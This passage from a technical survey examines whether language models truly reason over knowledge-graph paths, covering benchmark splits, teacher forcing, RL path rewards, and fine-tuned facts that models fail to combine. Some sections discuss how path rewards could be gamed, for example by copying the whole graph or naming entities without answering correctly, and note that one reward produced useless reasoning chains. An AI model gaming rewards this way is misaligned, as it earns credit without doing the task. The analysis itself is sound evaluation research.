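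### Shared relation sequences, and splits that remove them

If the training and test questions share relation sequences, a model can write correct paths by recalling the usual sequence for a type of question. *Beyond I.I.D* (Gu, Sadler and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme case in SimpleQuestions, an older benchmark of one-hop questions. It has 108,442 questions but only 2,004 distinct query forms, an average of 54 per form. More than 3,000 of the questions ask where someone was born. A model that has learned to write the birthplace relation after "Where was … born?" can write the correct path for all of them.

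Some of this is knowledge that the model needs, because it can't use a graph without knowing what the relations are called. But a high test score doesn't show that the model can put relations together in a new way. Gu and colleagues built GrailQA, a set of 64,331 questions, to test this separately. They define three levels by comparing S(q), the relations, classes and functions in a question's query, with S(train), all those in the training set:

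```
i.i.d.:         S(q) ⊆ S(train), and the question follows the training distribution
compositional:  S(q) ⊆ S(train), but the query form does not occur in training
zero-shot:      S(q) contains at least one item that is not in S(train)
```

In a compositional test using the Glass Harbour relations, a model might be trained on questions about where directors were born and which country a city is in, and then be asked for a director's country of birth. In a zero-shot test, a question might be about who composed the film's music when no training question used a relation for composers. Half the test questions in GrailQA are zero-shot, and the rest are split equally between compositional and i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) questions.

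Gu and colleagues trained models that write or rank database queries, which contain the relation sequence. One version represents words with GloVe, a fixed list of word vectors. The other uses BERT, a pretrained language model that reads each relation name together with the question. The table gives the F1 of the models' answers.

| System | I.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the query, GloVe | 51.6 | 18.5 | 3.1 |
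| Writes the query, BERT | 53.9 | 36.0 | 29.3 |
| Ranks candidate queries, GloVe | 67.3 | 47.8 | 33.8 |
| Ranks candidate queries, BERT | 67.0 | 53.9 | 55.7 |

The two models that write queries score almost the same on familiar questions, but on questions with new relations the GloVe version scores 3.1 and the other 29.3. In one example, about the home games of the Oakland Raiders, the GloVe version chose a relation for a team's stadium, which it had seen in training, instead of the correct American football relation, which it hadn't. The ranking systems consider only queries that fit the facts near the question's entity. Gu and colleagues suggest that this helps because it rules out many familiar but irrelevant queries.

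Later fine-tuned systems score much higher but still lose accuracy on unfamiliar questions. *GAPD* (2026) lists validation results on GrailQA for DecAF, a 2022 system, with an F1 of 92.4 on i.i.d. questions, 79.8 on compositional ones and 77.3 on zero-shot ones. A system without fine-tuning can avoid this drop. *PPoGA* (2026) prompts GPT-3.5 to plan and search the graph, and reports 82.3% on zero-shot questions against 78.9% overall. GPT-3.5 was not fine-tuned on GrailQA, which would have made some relations more familiar to it than others, though its original training data may have included many of them.

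High scores on two more common benchmarks, WebQSP and CWQ, are weak evidence of generalisation. *FC-KBQA* (2023) describes WebQSP as an i.i.d. benchmark and finds unseen relations or classes in only 576 of CWQ's 3,519 test questions, about 16%. Jiang and Usbeck (2022), in *Knowledge Graph Question Answering Datasets and Their Generalizability*, reviewed 25 datasets, found many of them unsuitable for measuring generalisation, and proposed re-splitting the existing questions instead of writing new ones.

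A split's label can also mislead. The compositional test in *HOME-KGQA* (2026), a benchmark about household activities, holds out operators such as COUNT and MIN rather than new combinations of familiar relations. GrailQA's definitions don't cover entities, so a test answer may also be a training answer. None of these splits can detect Model B, because a model could correctly write a path it had never seen in training and still take its answer from elsewhere.

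### Easy later steps and a hard first choice

Supervised fine-tuning normally uses teacher forcing. When the model learns to predict the third step of a path, its input contains the correct first two steps, even if the model would have written something else. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows that a model trained this way can learn the later steps perfectly without learning to choose the first one.

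The task uses artificial graphs in which several arms lead out from a central node. The prompt lists the edges in random order and names the centre and a goal, which is the end of one arm. The model has to write the path from the centre to the goal. This is hard because the model must choose the right arm before it writes anything else, although tracing the path back from the goal would be easy, since only one edge leads into each node.

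Under teacher forcing, the model always has the correct previous node, so to predict the next one it only has to find the edge that starts there and copy the other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. The copying rule doesn't work for the first choice, since many edges start at the centre. But once the model has learned the rule, predicting the later nodes no longer helps it learn the route back from the goal. It has to learn the whole backward search from the first token alone, and its prediction of that token is right only if every step of the search is right.

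The experimenters trained small Transformers from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba models, which have a different architecture, on 200,000 examples until training accuracy was perfect. On new graphs of the same shape, the models did no better than guessing, finding the right path about 1/d of the time, where d is the number of arms. When the experimenters started a model on a random arm, it followed that arm to the end nearly 100% of the time in almost every setting, even though the arm usually led to the wrong place.

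Per-step accuracy can be high despite this failure. Suppose a graph has five arms and the model must write four nodes. If the model guesses the first node and copies the rest, it gets the first node right 20% of the time and the others 100% of the time when it is given correct prefixes. Its average accuracy per step is 80%, but it completes only 20% of paths correctly.

The results of two changes to the training support this explanation. Models trained to write the path backwards from the goal could solve the task, even when trained from scratch. When the experimenters hid the correct earlier nodes during training, most models couldn't fit the training data, but on some easier graphs they learned the task and generalised. The error comes at the first step, and the steps after it follow a valid path to the wrong endpoint, so the problem is different from the gradual build-up of small mistakes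 in a long text.

A gold path for the Glass Harbour director question is less vulnerable, because the word "director" identifies the first relation. The difficulty returns with "Which actor in Glass Harbour was born in Poland?" if the film has five actors. The model must name an actor before it writes where that actor was born. In training, the correct actor is already in the prefix when the model learns the birthplace triple, so it can copy that triple from the graph. It may never learn to check all five birthplaces first. Starting the path from Poland, or listing every actor's birthplace before choosing, would avoid the problem.

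The answer term has a similar weakness, because the answer always follows a correct path during training but follows whatever path the model has written in use. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how this mismatch can turn one wrong choice into a series of errors. An early mistake will carry through to the answer if the model relies on its own path, but a model with a bypass may still answer correctly, which can hide the mistake.

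### Did fine-tuning add facts or teach the use of earlier hops?

*Omanic* fine-tunes Qwen3-8B on 10,296 machine-written four-hop questions and tests it on 967 that people reviewed. One question asks which political party in the home country of *Candida*'s author was founded *n* years before 1968, where *n* is the number of three-person committees that can be formed from seven people. The intermediate answers are Bernard Shaw, Ireland and 35, and the model chooses the final answer, Fine Gael, from four parties.

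*Omanic* concludes that fine-tuning mainly taught the model to use earlier answers to narrow down the next one. The main evidence is the model's entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several options and low when it concentrates on one. For each hop, the model receives the full question and the correct answers to all earlier hops. Without step-by-step reasoning, the original model's entropy rises from hop to hop, while the fine-tuned model's falls. *Omanic* also notes that the original model becomes at least as certain as the fine-tuned one when it reasons step by step. A change of prompt can't add facts, so the original model presumably had many of them already.

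That last comparison is the best evidence against the idea that fine-tuning mainly added facts, but the design can't rule that idea out. Entropy measures certainty, and a model can be certain of a wrong answer. Besides its position, the fourth hop differs from the others because it is the hardest and has the same answer options as the full question. Fine-tuning on full questions therefore gives the model direct practice with fourth-hop answers, which could lower its entropy there even if it doesn't use the earlier hops.

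A second result makes this alternative more plausible. When the model answers each hop's question without the full question or the list of earlier answers, the difference in entropy between the original and fine-tuned models still grows from the first hop to the fourth. *Omanic* argues that added facts would have helped all hops about equally, but that would be true only if the training data had taught facts about all hops equally, which the experiment doesn't check.

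Some of the accuracy gain seems specific to multiple choice. Fine-tuning raised multiple-choice accuracy from 25.65%, about what guessing gives with four options, to 53.62%. When the model had to write the answer, exact matches rose only from 9.26% to 10.97%. A model that had learned either many new facts or a general method for combining them should have improved more on written answers. The fine-tuned model may instead have become better at ruling out wrong options. A more direct test would give the model a false answer to an earlier hop, such as France instead of Ireland, and check whether its next answer changes to match.

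### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning scores text that the model has written, which removes the mismatch in teacher forcing. If the model starts with the wrong actor, it has to continue from that actor and receives a low score at the end. But the score still depends only on the text, so Models A and B receive the same reward whether it counts just the final answer or the path as well.

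Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore-on-Graph*, train models with 7 and 8 billion parameters in three stages, always with the graph in the prompt. In the first, the model imitates long chains of reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the second, it writes several chains for each question, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. This method is called GRPO, and the score at this stage is the F1 of the final answers. The third stage adds a path reward:

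```
path reward  = gold triples whose three names all occur in the reasoning / all gold triples
total reward = answer F1 + α × path reward
```

To obtain gold triples for a benchmark that has none, a program searches for all paths between the question and answer entities up to a maximum length. Gemini then rejects those that don't fit the question. This filtering should remove many accidental paths, such as *produced in*, though it depends on Gemini's judgement.

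With Llama 3.1 8B, the two stages of reinforcement learning raised Hits@1 on CWQ from 70.5% to 86.6% and on WebQSP from 86.3% to 92.8%. Most of the gain came from the answer reward. In a separate comparison, removing the path reward lowered Hits@1 on CWQ only from 82.6% to 81.5% and F1 from 73.9 to 70.8.

The path reward looks easy to exploit. It checks only whether the names occur somewhere in the reasoning, in any order, so "Glass Harbour was not directed by Ana Ruiz" would count as a match. It also doesn't penalise extra triples, so a model could earn full marks by copying the whole graph. The models don't seem to have done this, since the path reward shortened their outputs on CWQ from an average length of 2,067 to 1,528.

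Yan and colleagues also measured the share of gold triples that the model found, which was 61.5% after imitation, 68.9% after training on answers alone, and 72.3% with the path reward. The first increase is more informative because nothing at that stage rewarded the model for mentioning gold triples, so finding them seems to have helped it answer. The second increase may show only that the model learned to write what was rewarded.

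The balance between the two rewards matters too. In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha (2026) train a 14-billion-parameter model on medical questions of one to three hops and test it on questions of up to five, which is a good check against memorised path shapes. Their reward gives 0.1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, plus up to 1.5 for mentioning the entities on the gold path, though a penalty for repetition can lower this path part. A wrong answer that mentions every entity can therefore earn 0.5, while a correct answer that mentions none earns 0.1. The model earns most by doing both, but if it can't, naming the entities earns more than answering correctly. Kansal and Jha report that some other rewards they tried were worse, including one for the quality and length of the reasoning, which was often unstable and led the model to write useless chains.

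In SPARK, from Park and colleagues, one model writes its own training questions and answers them, rather than using a fixed set. As proposer, it receives a path sampled from the graph and writes a question whose answer is the last node. As solver, it receives only the question and writes eight answers. The reward combines the answer's correctness, how well its numbers and concepts match facts along the path, and a path reward, which is the share of consecutive node pairs on the path that are joined by an edge in the graph.

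As described, this path reward can't teach the solver to reason along the path, because it checks the path that the proposer received, not anything the solver wrote. That path came from the graph, so its edges exist and its score is normally 1. All eight answers to a question get the same path score, so the path reward has no effect once training compares each answer with the group's average.

Yet Park and colleagues report that adding the path reward to the answer reward raised Path F1 from 0.41 to 0.57, while adding the consistency reward, which does depend on the solver's answer, raised it only to 0.44. One possible explanation is that a rule keeps only answers with a total reward above 0.5, so a constant bonus lets more answers pass and changes the training data. The code may also differ from the description.

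The gains in accuracy are uncertain as well. On three-hop questions, SPARK reaches 60.32%, against 53.32% for self-play without rewards from the graph. With 150 questions at each number of hops, the difference is about ten questions, which could easily be due to chance.

### When the path is the training target

Before any training on paths, a model has no special reason to write the gold path unless it helps with the answer. Suppose that models which reason along the path write it for 60% of questions, and models which bypass it write it for 20%. If both kinds are equally common, a gold path raises the probability that the model reasoned from 50% to 75%:

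```
0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75
```

If both kinds are trained on gold paths until they write them for 95% and 93% of questions, the same calculation gives 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.93), or about 51%. The paths are much better, but they are now almost no evidence of where the answers came from. Path overlap is still a good measure of whether a model has learned to write gold paths. Measuring causal faithfulness requires a test that the training didn't reward, such as editing the path and checking whether the answer changes.

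Some systems go further and block every token that would take the path outside the graph. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024) stores the valid paths in a trie, a tree in which each branch is a permitted continuation. *Decoding on Graphs* (2024) updates its trie as the chain grows, so that each step must be a triple connected to the question or to earlier steps. After "Ana Ruiz, *born in*", the model can write only "Lodz", even if it assigns "Krakow" a higher probability.

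Restricting the model to permitted tokens removes invented facts from the path, which helps readers. But a model that chose permitted tokens at random would also write only valid paths, so validity is no longer evidence of what the model has learned. The restriction also makes later steps easier. Once the model has chosen *directed by* and *born in*, the graph supplies Ana Ruiz and Lodz. The model decides only which relations to follow and when to stop, and it can still choose *produced in*.

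*Graph-constrained Reasoning* constrains decoding only between the markers that open and close the path. The model then writes its answer by ordinary decoding, so it can produce a valid path through Lodz and still take "Poland" from memory.

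## Facts stored by fine-tuning that the model cannot combine

A model fine-tuned on the Glass Harbour triples has only its weights to draw on when a developer asks about the film with no graph in the prompt. Such a model usually can't combine two stored facts if it has to answer without first writing a path, even if it recalls both almost perfectly.

### The known-hops test

In the basic test, the experimenter first asks the model two single-hop questions, such as "Who directed Glass Harbour?" and "In which city was Ana Ruiz born?" The experimenter asks the combined question, "In which city was the director of Glass Harbour born?", only if the model gets both right, and the model must answer it immediately.

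```
composition accuracy = combined questions answered correctly, all hops known
                       / combined questions with all hops known
```

The filter separates a model that can't combine facts from one that lacks them. The combined question must also be absent from training in any wording, because otherwise the model may have memorised the answer "Lodz". Experimenters can guarantee this for invented facts, but rarely for facts from pretraining, the model's original training on a large body of text.

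In *Triggering Multi-Hop Reasoning for Question Answering in Language Models*, Misra, Nogueira dos Santos and Shakeri (2023) fine-tuned two T5 models on about 95,000 Wikidata triples. Given "Inception; director", for example, the models had to produce "Christopher Nolan". They learned about 96% of the triples, but their accuracy on two-hop questions rose by at most 2.2 percentage points. Misra and colleagues suggest that the models had the facts but couldn't chain them.

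That is only part of the explanation, because the models had stored the facts mainly as triples. Even after further fine-tuning on questions in ordinary English, the larger, 11-billion-parameter model answered only 43.6% of one-hop questions correctly. If each hop succeeded independently at that rate and combining them caused no further errors, the model would answer about 19% of two-hop questions correctly (0.436²), compared with the 13.5% it got. Much of the failure may therefore occur in getting from an English question to a stored triple.

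The same model reached 29.4% when Misra and colleagues trained it to turn the question into a start entity and a relation sequence, then write out the whole path. They trained only extra input vectors and left the model's weights unchanged, so the weights almost certainly held the necessary facts already.

### The Knowing-Using Gap

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of the test in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*. They took facts from two graphs in a benchmark called STaRK, one biomedical and one academic, and turned each triple into a question for fine-tuning. They call the difference between recalling the facts and using them the Knowing-Using Gap, and measure it in two ways:

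```
accuracy gap = accuracy on single facts − accuracy on combined questions
time lag     = epoch of reliable combined answers − epoch of recall
```

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The accuracy gap applies at the end of training.

The combined questions involve either chaining or intersection. In a chaining question, the model learns that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in "embryo" and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. It must then say which drug targets the genes expressed in embryo. In an intersection question, the model learns that the protein ALB carries the drug acitretin and that ALB carries propiolactone, along with distracting facts such as a side effect of acitretin. It must then name the protein that carries both.

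To check that the facts were new, Dai and colleagues asked six models 1,000 single-hop questions from each graph before fine-tuning. The models answered between 3.8% and 6.0% correctly. These low scores don't prove that the facts were new, since many genes are expressed in an embryo and a model that knew about IGFBP3 could still have named another one. But prior knowledge should make the facts easier to combine, so it can't explain why the models failed to combine them.

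The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning on 1,000 facts at once, for four of the six models.

| Model | Biomedical: single facts | Chaining | Intersection | Academic: single facts | Chaining | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 79.3% | 99.1% | 4.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 77.4% | 98.2% | 6.8% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.4% | 10.2% | 87.4% | 97.5% | 8.2% | 98.2% |
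| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.6% | 18.2% | 79.5% | 97.5% | 7.2% | 98.2% |

Missing facts can't explain the chaining results. Qwen2.5-7B failed to recall about four of its 1,000 biomedical facts, which would affect about four of the 500 chaining questions, or a few more if some questions share a fact. The number of training facts also made little difference. Chaining accuracy stayed between 8% and 18% when Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 100 to 10,000 facts.

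They measured the lag in separate runs, each teaching the model only the facts needed for one question. With LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, Qwen2.5-3B could recall the facts after 10.9 epochs on average and answer the chaining question reliably after 16.9. By the end of training, it answered 32% of the chaining questions. Training all the weights shortened the lag from 6.0 epochs to 2.1 and raised final accuracy to 61%.

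The true lag may be longer, because the average for chaining includes only runs that succeeded. Success required ten correct epochs in a row out of 30, so a run that began to succeed after epoch 21 didn't count. Success in these runs is also weak evidence that the model combined anything. In the IGFBP3 example, the model trains on two answers, and only one of them is a drug. A model could pass by repeating whichever recent answer is of the right type, so the runs with 1,000 facts are a better test.

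### Why intersection questions are a weaker test

The correct answer to an intersection question is also the answer to a training question. The model has learned to output "ALB" when asked for the carrier of acitretin, so it can give the same answer for the carrier of acitretin and propiolactone from that one fact, ignoring propiolactone. For the chaining question, the training data never pairs "embryo" with mecasermin, so recalling one fact about the embryo gives only the gene.

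Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found a similar split in MQuAKE, a benchmark that changes a fact and then asks questions that depend on it. When the new fact is the last hop, the answer is the name the model has just learned, and fine-tuned models get 81% to 89% of the questions right. When the new fact comes first, it supplies only the bridge entity, and they get only about 30% right. For example, a model might learn that a person is now a citizen of Japan and then have to name the head of state of that person's country. Of the 300 two-hop cases on which Shi tested Qwen2.5-7B, 241 were of the easier kind, so an overall score on them is weak evidence of whether the model can use a new fact as a bridge.

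### Self-patching

Dai and colleagues then looked for the missing facts inside the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and after each layer every token has a vector of activations, the model's working representation of that token. Their method, self-patching, moves these activations between layers:

1. Give the fine-tuned model a chaining question, and save the activations of the first entity's tokens ("embryo") after one layer, say layer 20.
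2. Give it the same question again and, at another layer, say layer 12, replace the activations of those tokens with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the answer is now correct.
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers.

The copied activations come from the same model reading the same question, so they add no outside information. If copying them makes the answer correct, the model probably already had the information it needed, but in a layer where it couldn't use it.

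For Qwen2.5-7B on the biomedical facts, chaining accuracy rose from 12.4% to 50.4%. Across all six models and both graphs, it rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. Copying from early or late layers into the middle layers worked best. Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stores a fact where the model can recall it directly, but that the fact often does not reach the middle layers, where they believe the model does multi-step reasoning.

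The 50.4% is an upper bound. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, which makes 784 pairs, and a question counts as recovered if any pair gives the right answer. No one could obtain this accuracy in use, because choosing the pair requires knowing the answer. With so many attempts, some could also succeed by luck. If each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of hitting the right answer by accident, about 54% of questions would seem to recover. Real attempts are far from independent, because neighbouring layers have similar activations, so luck should explain much less than that.

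A control that used activations from an unrelated question reached 19.4%. This comparison favours self-patching because the control copied activations only into the same layer they came from, which gave it 28 attempts per question instead of 784. A fairer control would try the unrelated activations in every pair of layers.

Comparing token positions provides better evidence. In about 500 runs where Qwen2.5-7B had memorised the facts but never learned to combine them, patching the entity's tokens gave an average score of 0.64, against 0.14 for a random position. If the patch worked only by luck, the random position should have done about as well. Patching also worked with activations from the single-hop training question instead of the chaining question, and mostly at the same pairs of layers. This suggests that the patch moves the stored fact.

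Dai and colleagues also asked the model to reason in two written steps. Qwen2.5-7B then answered 39.0% of the chaining questions correctly in one attempt, without anyone choosing a layer. Its accuracy on intersection questions fell from 77.4% to 39.8%, perhaps partly because the scoring rejected any output without the label "Answer:".

### Training the middle layers

If the fact is in the wrong layer, training might move it. Dai and colleagues therefore add a second term to the loss, in a method called layer-wise representation self-distillation (LRSD):

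```
loss = answer loss + λ × ‖m − s‖² / ‖s‖²
```

Here m is the entity's activation halfway through the model's layers, and s is its activation three-quarters of the way through. Training holds s fixed, so m has to become more like s, and λ sets how strongly training enforces this. The training data still contains only single-hop questions, and the finished model runs without patching.

With λ = 1, chaining accuracy rose from 9.6% to 18.7% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 8.5% to 16.6% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Accuracy rose less for two Llama models, from 8.9% to 10.6% and from 13.2% to 15.7%. LRSD beat plain fine-tuning in all 12 paired runs, so the effect is probably real, but the best model still answers more than 80% of questions incorrectly.

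Shi tried LRSD on 213 MQuAKE questions in which the new fact supplies the bridge entity, and it did worse than plain fine-tuning. Its accuracy on three models was 23%, 11% and 25%, while plain fine-tuning reached 30% on each. LRSD also damaged other knowledge. Of the unrelated questions Qwen2.5-7B could answer before fine-tuning, it still answered 83% after plain fine-tuning but only 55% after LRSD. The set-ups differ, since Shi trained a separate set of added weights for each edit and the second hop was a fact from pretraining. Even so, a method that fixed a general fault in how fine-tuning stores facts should have helped there too.

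### The same chains from the prompt and from memory

Fine-tuning may not be the only cause of the difficulty. The Wikidata half of *ImplicitHop* compares how well a model combines facts given in its prompt with how well it combines facts from memory, in both cases without written reasoning. In the prompt test, the facts appear under invented names, among 16 decoy chains that use the same relations. In the memory test, the prompt contains only the question, and the researchers use a chain only if the model has answered each hop correctly on its own.

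They also removed chains with obvious shortcuts, where two entities that are not neighbours on the chain have a direct link in Wikidata. This rule would exclude the Glass Harbour question because of its *produced in* link. The table gives results for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, or for Kimi alone where marked.

| Hops | Facts in the prompt | Facts in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 37–64% |
| 3 | 94% or more | – |
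| 4 | 81% (Kimi) | 12% or less |
| 5 | 58% (Kimi) | 12% or less |
| 6 | 4–29% | 2–6% |

At two hops, the task is trivial when the prompt supplies the facts, but models relying on memory fail on between a third and two thirds of the chains. The models learned these facts in pretraining and were not fine-tuned on the chains, so the table shows how hard it is to combine remembered facts in general, not the effect of fine-tuning. The two-hop figures are well above the 12.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, but the entities in these chains are popular, and pretraining text may state some of the combined answers outright, even though direct links were removed from the graph.

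Putting facts in the prompt doesn't always make them easy to combine. In the other half of *ImplicitHop*, the prompt lists the edges of a random graph with 50 to 60 nodes. The same three models correctly named a neighbour of a given node 99% to 100% of the time, but a node exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. The second task may be harder partly because the model has to rule out closer nodes.

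### One new fact and one old one

Models are better at combining two facts when only one of them is new. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) first tested pairs of invented facts, for example that Russ's spouse is Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training data included the combined question and its answer for 450 of these chains, to teach the skill, but only the single facts for another 243. Four models, among them Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, learned the single facts and could combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. Without writing it out, they did no better than chance on the 243 chains.

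Balesni and colleagues then taught Llama 3 8B invented facts linking fictional people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and asked who created that person's favourite language. The model answered about 20% of these questions correctly, compared with about 65% when the question named the real thing directly. Since the people don't exist, no text could have contained the combined answers, so the model must have combined an old fact with a new one at least some of the time.

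Accuracy was also above chance when both invented facts appeared in the same training document. This is weaker evidence, because the model may just have learned to link Russ to Showing. The same doubt applies to Fonseka and Jha's finding that their models did better on multi-hop questions when trained on each triple together with others from the same passage.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, studied how this kind of combination works. They use the term "extractive structures" for the parts of a model that look up a newly stored fact and process it into an answer. In one set of questions, the new fact is the first hop. For example, the model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo and has to infer that people in his city speak Japanese. In the other set, the new fact is the second hop. For example,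 the model learns that John Doe is mayor of Tokyo and has to infer that he is mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple.

OLMo-7B was fine-tuned on the new facts with some of its 32 layers kept fixed. The table gives the average rank of the correct combined answer among a set of options, where 0 means it came first.

| Layers kept fixed | New fact is the first hop | New fact is the second hop |
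|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no training) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model recalled the single facts perfectly in the first three rows, so a recall test would not have distinguished them. The model retrieves a fact stored only in late layers too late to use it as a first hop, and a fact stored only in early layers is of little use as a second hop. Even when Balesni and colleagues forced first-hop facts into lower layers and second-hop facts into higher ones, the model couldn't combine two invented facts.

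The order of the training data also matters. Feng and colleagues made up two relations, "dax" and "wug", and assigned each city an animal. If John Doe dax Tokyo and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then John Doe wug the tiger. A model that learned the dax facts before their wug consequences, or mixed with them, could later derive wug consequences for new people. A model that learned the consequences first was much worse at this, although it trained on the same sentences.

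Their explanation is that a model which already knows a fact can learn its consequence by learning to extract the fact from its weights, while a model without the fact can only memorise the consequence. To test this, they took the change in the weights from the second half of training, when the model learned the consequences, and added it to a model that had learned different dax facts. The average rank of the right answers for those facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13. In a control, adding the change from training on the consequences alone left the rank at 8.38. So the second half of training had taught the model something reusable, along with some memorised answers.

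The evidence is limited because an average rank close to 0 is easier to achieve than correct answers, and because models often combined the facts only at certain learning rates, which Feng and colleagues then focused on.

Shi attributes the problem to how the fact is stored. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to output "Japan", but the second hop requires the phrase "her country" to have the same effect inside the model as the word "Japan". Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds a loss term that pulls the activations for "the country of citizenship of" the person towards the original model's activations for "Japan" in "This is about Japan". On the 213 MQuAKE questions, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 30% to 71%. The unedited model scored 54% when asked the same questions about the original facts.

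LEGIBLE also raised Llama 3 8B from 17% to 49% on the questions about invented people and real things, the strongest result for plain single-hop training data. However, Qwen2.5-7B kept only 66% of its earlier facts about other people under the same relation after LEGIBLE, though plain fine-tuning left it with 42%. The second hop always came from pretraining, so these results don't show that the method would work when both facts are new, as in the mecasermin example.

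### Learning by rote first

In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) train a model in two phases. In the first, the model memorises pairs of names joined by a meaningless token, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". In the second, it sees some of the same pairs in a meaningful question, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", from which it can learn what [X] stands for. With 50 example pairs per relation and one wording of the question, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on new wordings rose from 36% to 76%.

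Those are single-hop questions. To test two-hop questions, Wu and colleagues linked pairs of people through the relation *mother* and linked the second person in each pair to a university. Accuracy on the combined question was 14% without the rote phase and 36% after 20 epochs of it. With both facts in the prompt, accuracy was 95%.

The two-hop gain is uncertain because it appears at only one setting. Accuracy was 14% after five, ten and fifteen epochs of rote learning. When the model had to choose from 100 options instead, it scored 16% after both fifteen and twenty epochs. The scoring also accepted any output of up to 50 tokens that contained the answer, so the model could name the intermediate person first.

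### Delayed generalisation in small models

Small models trained from scratch can learn to combine facts almost perfectly. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) generated a random graph with 2,000 entities and 200 relations, and trained an eight-layer Transformer on all of its triples and many of its two-hop combinations. By the time the model fitted the training data, after about 14,000 steps, its accuracy on new combinations had not exceeded 9.2%. When they trained it for about 50 times as long, that accuracy approached 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

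They attribute this to how much the model has to store. Suppose the graph has N triples and the training data has 7.2 combinations for each triple, as in this experiment. A model that memorises everything separately stores N + 7.2N = 8.2N facts. A model that combines triples stores each one once in its lower layers, to use as a first hop, and at most once more in its upper layers, to use as a second, so it stores no more than 2N. Training gradually favours the solution that stores fewer facts. With 18 combinations per triple, the difference is larger, and the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had fitted all the training data.

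The skill didn't extend to triples the model had seen only on their own. After 2 million steps, accuracy on combinations of those triples was still zero. Wang and colleagues argue that nothing in training had pushed the model to store a copy of those triples in its upper layers.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the experiment with the two hops separated. Their model could use a triple it had only seen alone as the first hop, but never as the second. When they made the upper four layers share weights with the lower four, so that the same stored facts were available for both hops, the model learned to handle all the cases.

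Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, used short biographies of 100,000 invented people instead of symbols. They trained GPT-2 models on single facts about everyone and, for one group, also on two-hop combinations such as the birthday of someone's friend. With the best mixture of formats, the model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about that group and 1% of those about everyone else, though it recalled 82% of the single facts about the others.

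Combined facts written as graph triples led to 71% accuracy for the first group when the triples left out the bridge entity, but only 2% when they named it. Gold paths always name the bridge entity, so a model trained on them could learn to write such paths without learning to answer when it can't write them.

### What differs between the experiments

| Experiment | Source of first fact | Source of second fact | Combined examples in training | Combined questions answered correctly |
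|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, biomedical | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | None | 12% |
| Balesni and colleagues, invented facts | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | For other people | Chance |
| Balesni and colleagues, half real | Fine-tuning | Pretraining | None added | About 20% |
| Shi, plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Pretraining | None added | About 30% |
| *ImplicitHop*, two hops | Pretraining | Pretraining | Unknown | 37–64% |
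| Wang and colleagues, new combinations | Training from scratch | Training from scratch | For the same triples | Nearly 100% |
| Wang and colleagues, triples seen alone | Training from scratch | Training from scratch | For other triples | 0% |

The models, question types and scoring also differ, so small differences between rows mean little. But most of the pattern fits the simple rule that a model can use a fact as a second hop if that fact already appeared as a second hop in its training. Pretraining text probably provides such examples for many facts about well-known things, since it refers to those things by description as well as by name, but single-hop fine-tuning questions don't. The results from Feng and colleagues fit less well, because OLMo-7B could make some use of a new fact as a second hop without any such training examples.

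If the rule holds, a developer can't teach a model to combine some of a graph's triples and expect the skill to carry over to the rest. Each triple would have to appear in combinations too. That makes the known-hops test harder to run, because the training data must not already answer the combined questions. The 76% from Karmim and colleagues has this problem, since the training text contained combined facts about the same people and the model may have recalled some of those answers whole.

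## Removing, replacing and renaming the evidence

A model that writes the gold path for the Glass Harbour question may have taken it from the prompt or recalled it from training. An experimenter can often find out which by changing the graph in the prompt and asking the question again, with the model's weights unchanged. The table shows how two idealised models would respond. The reasoner derives its answer from the triples in the prompt. The memoriser has learned to answer this question with "Poland" whatever the graph contains.

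| Change to the prompt | Reasoner | Memoriser |
|---|---|---|
| No graph | No answer, or a guess | Poland |
| Gold path deleted, other triples kept | No answer, or a guess | Poland |
| Graph about an unrelated subject | No answer, or a guess | Poland |
| Ana Ruiz's birthplace changed to Porto | Portugal | Poland |
| Every entity renamed, in the graph and in the question | The new name for Poland | No answer, or a guess |

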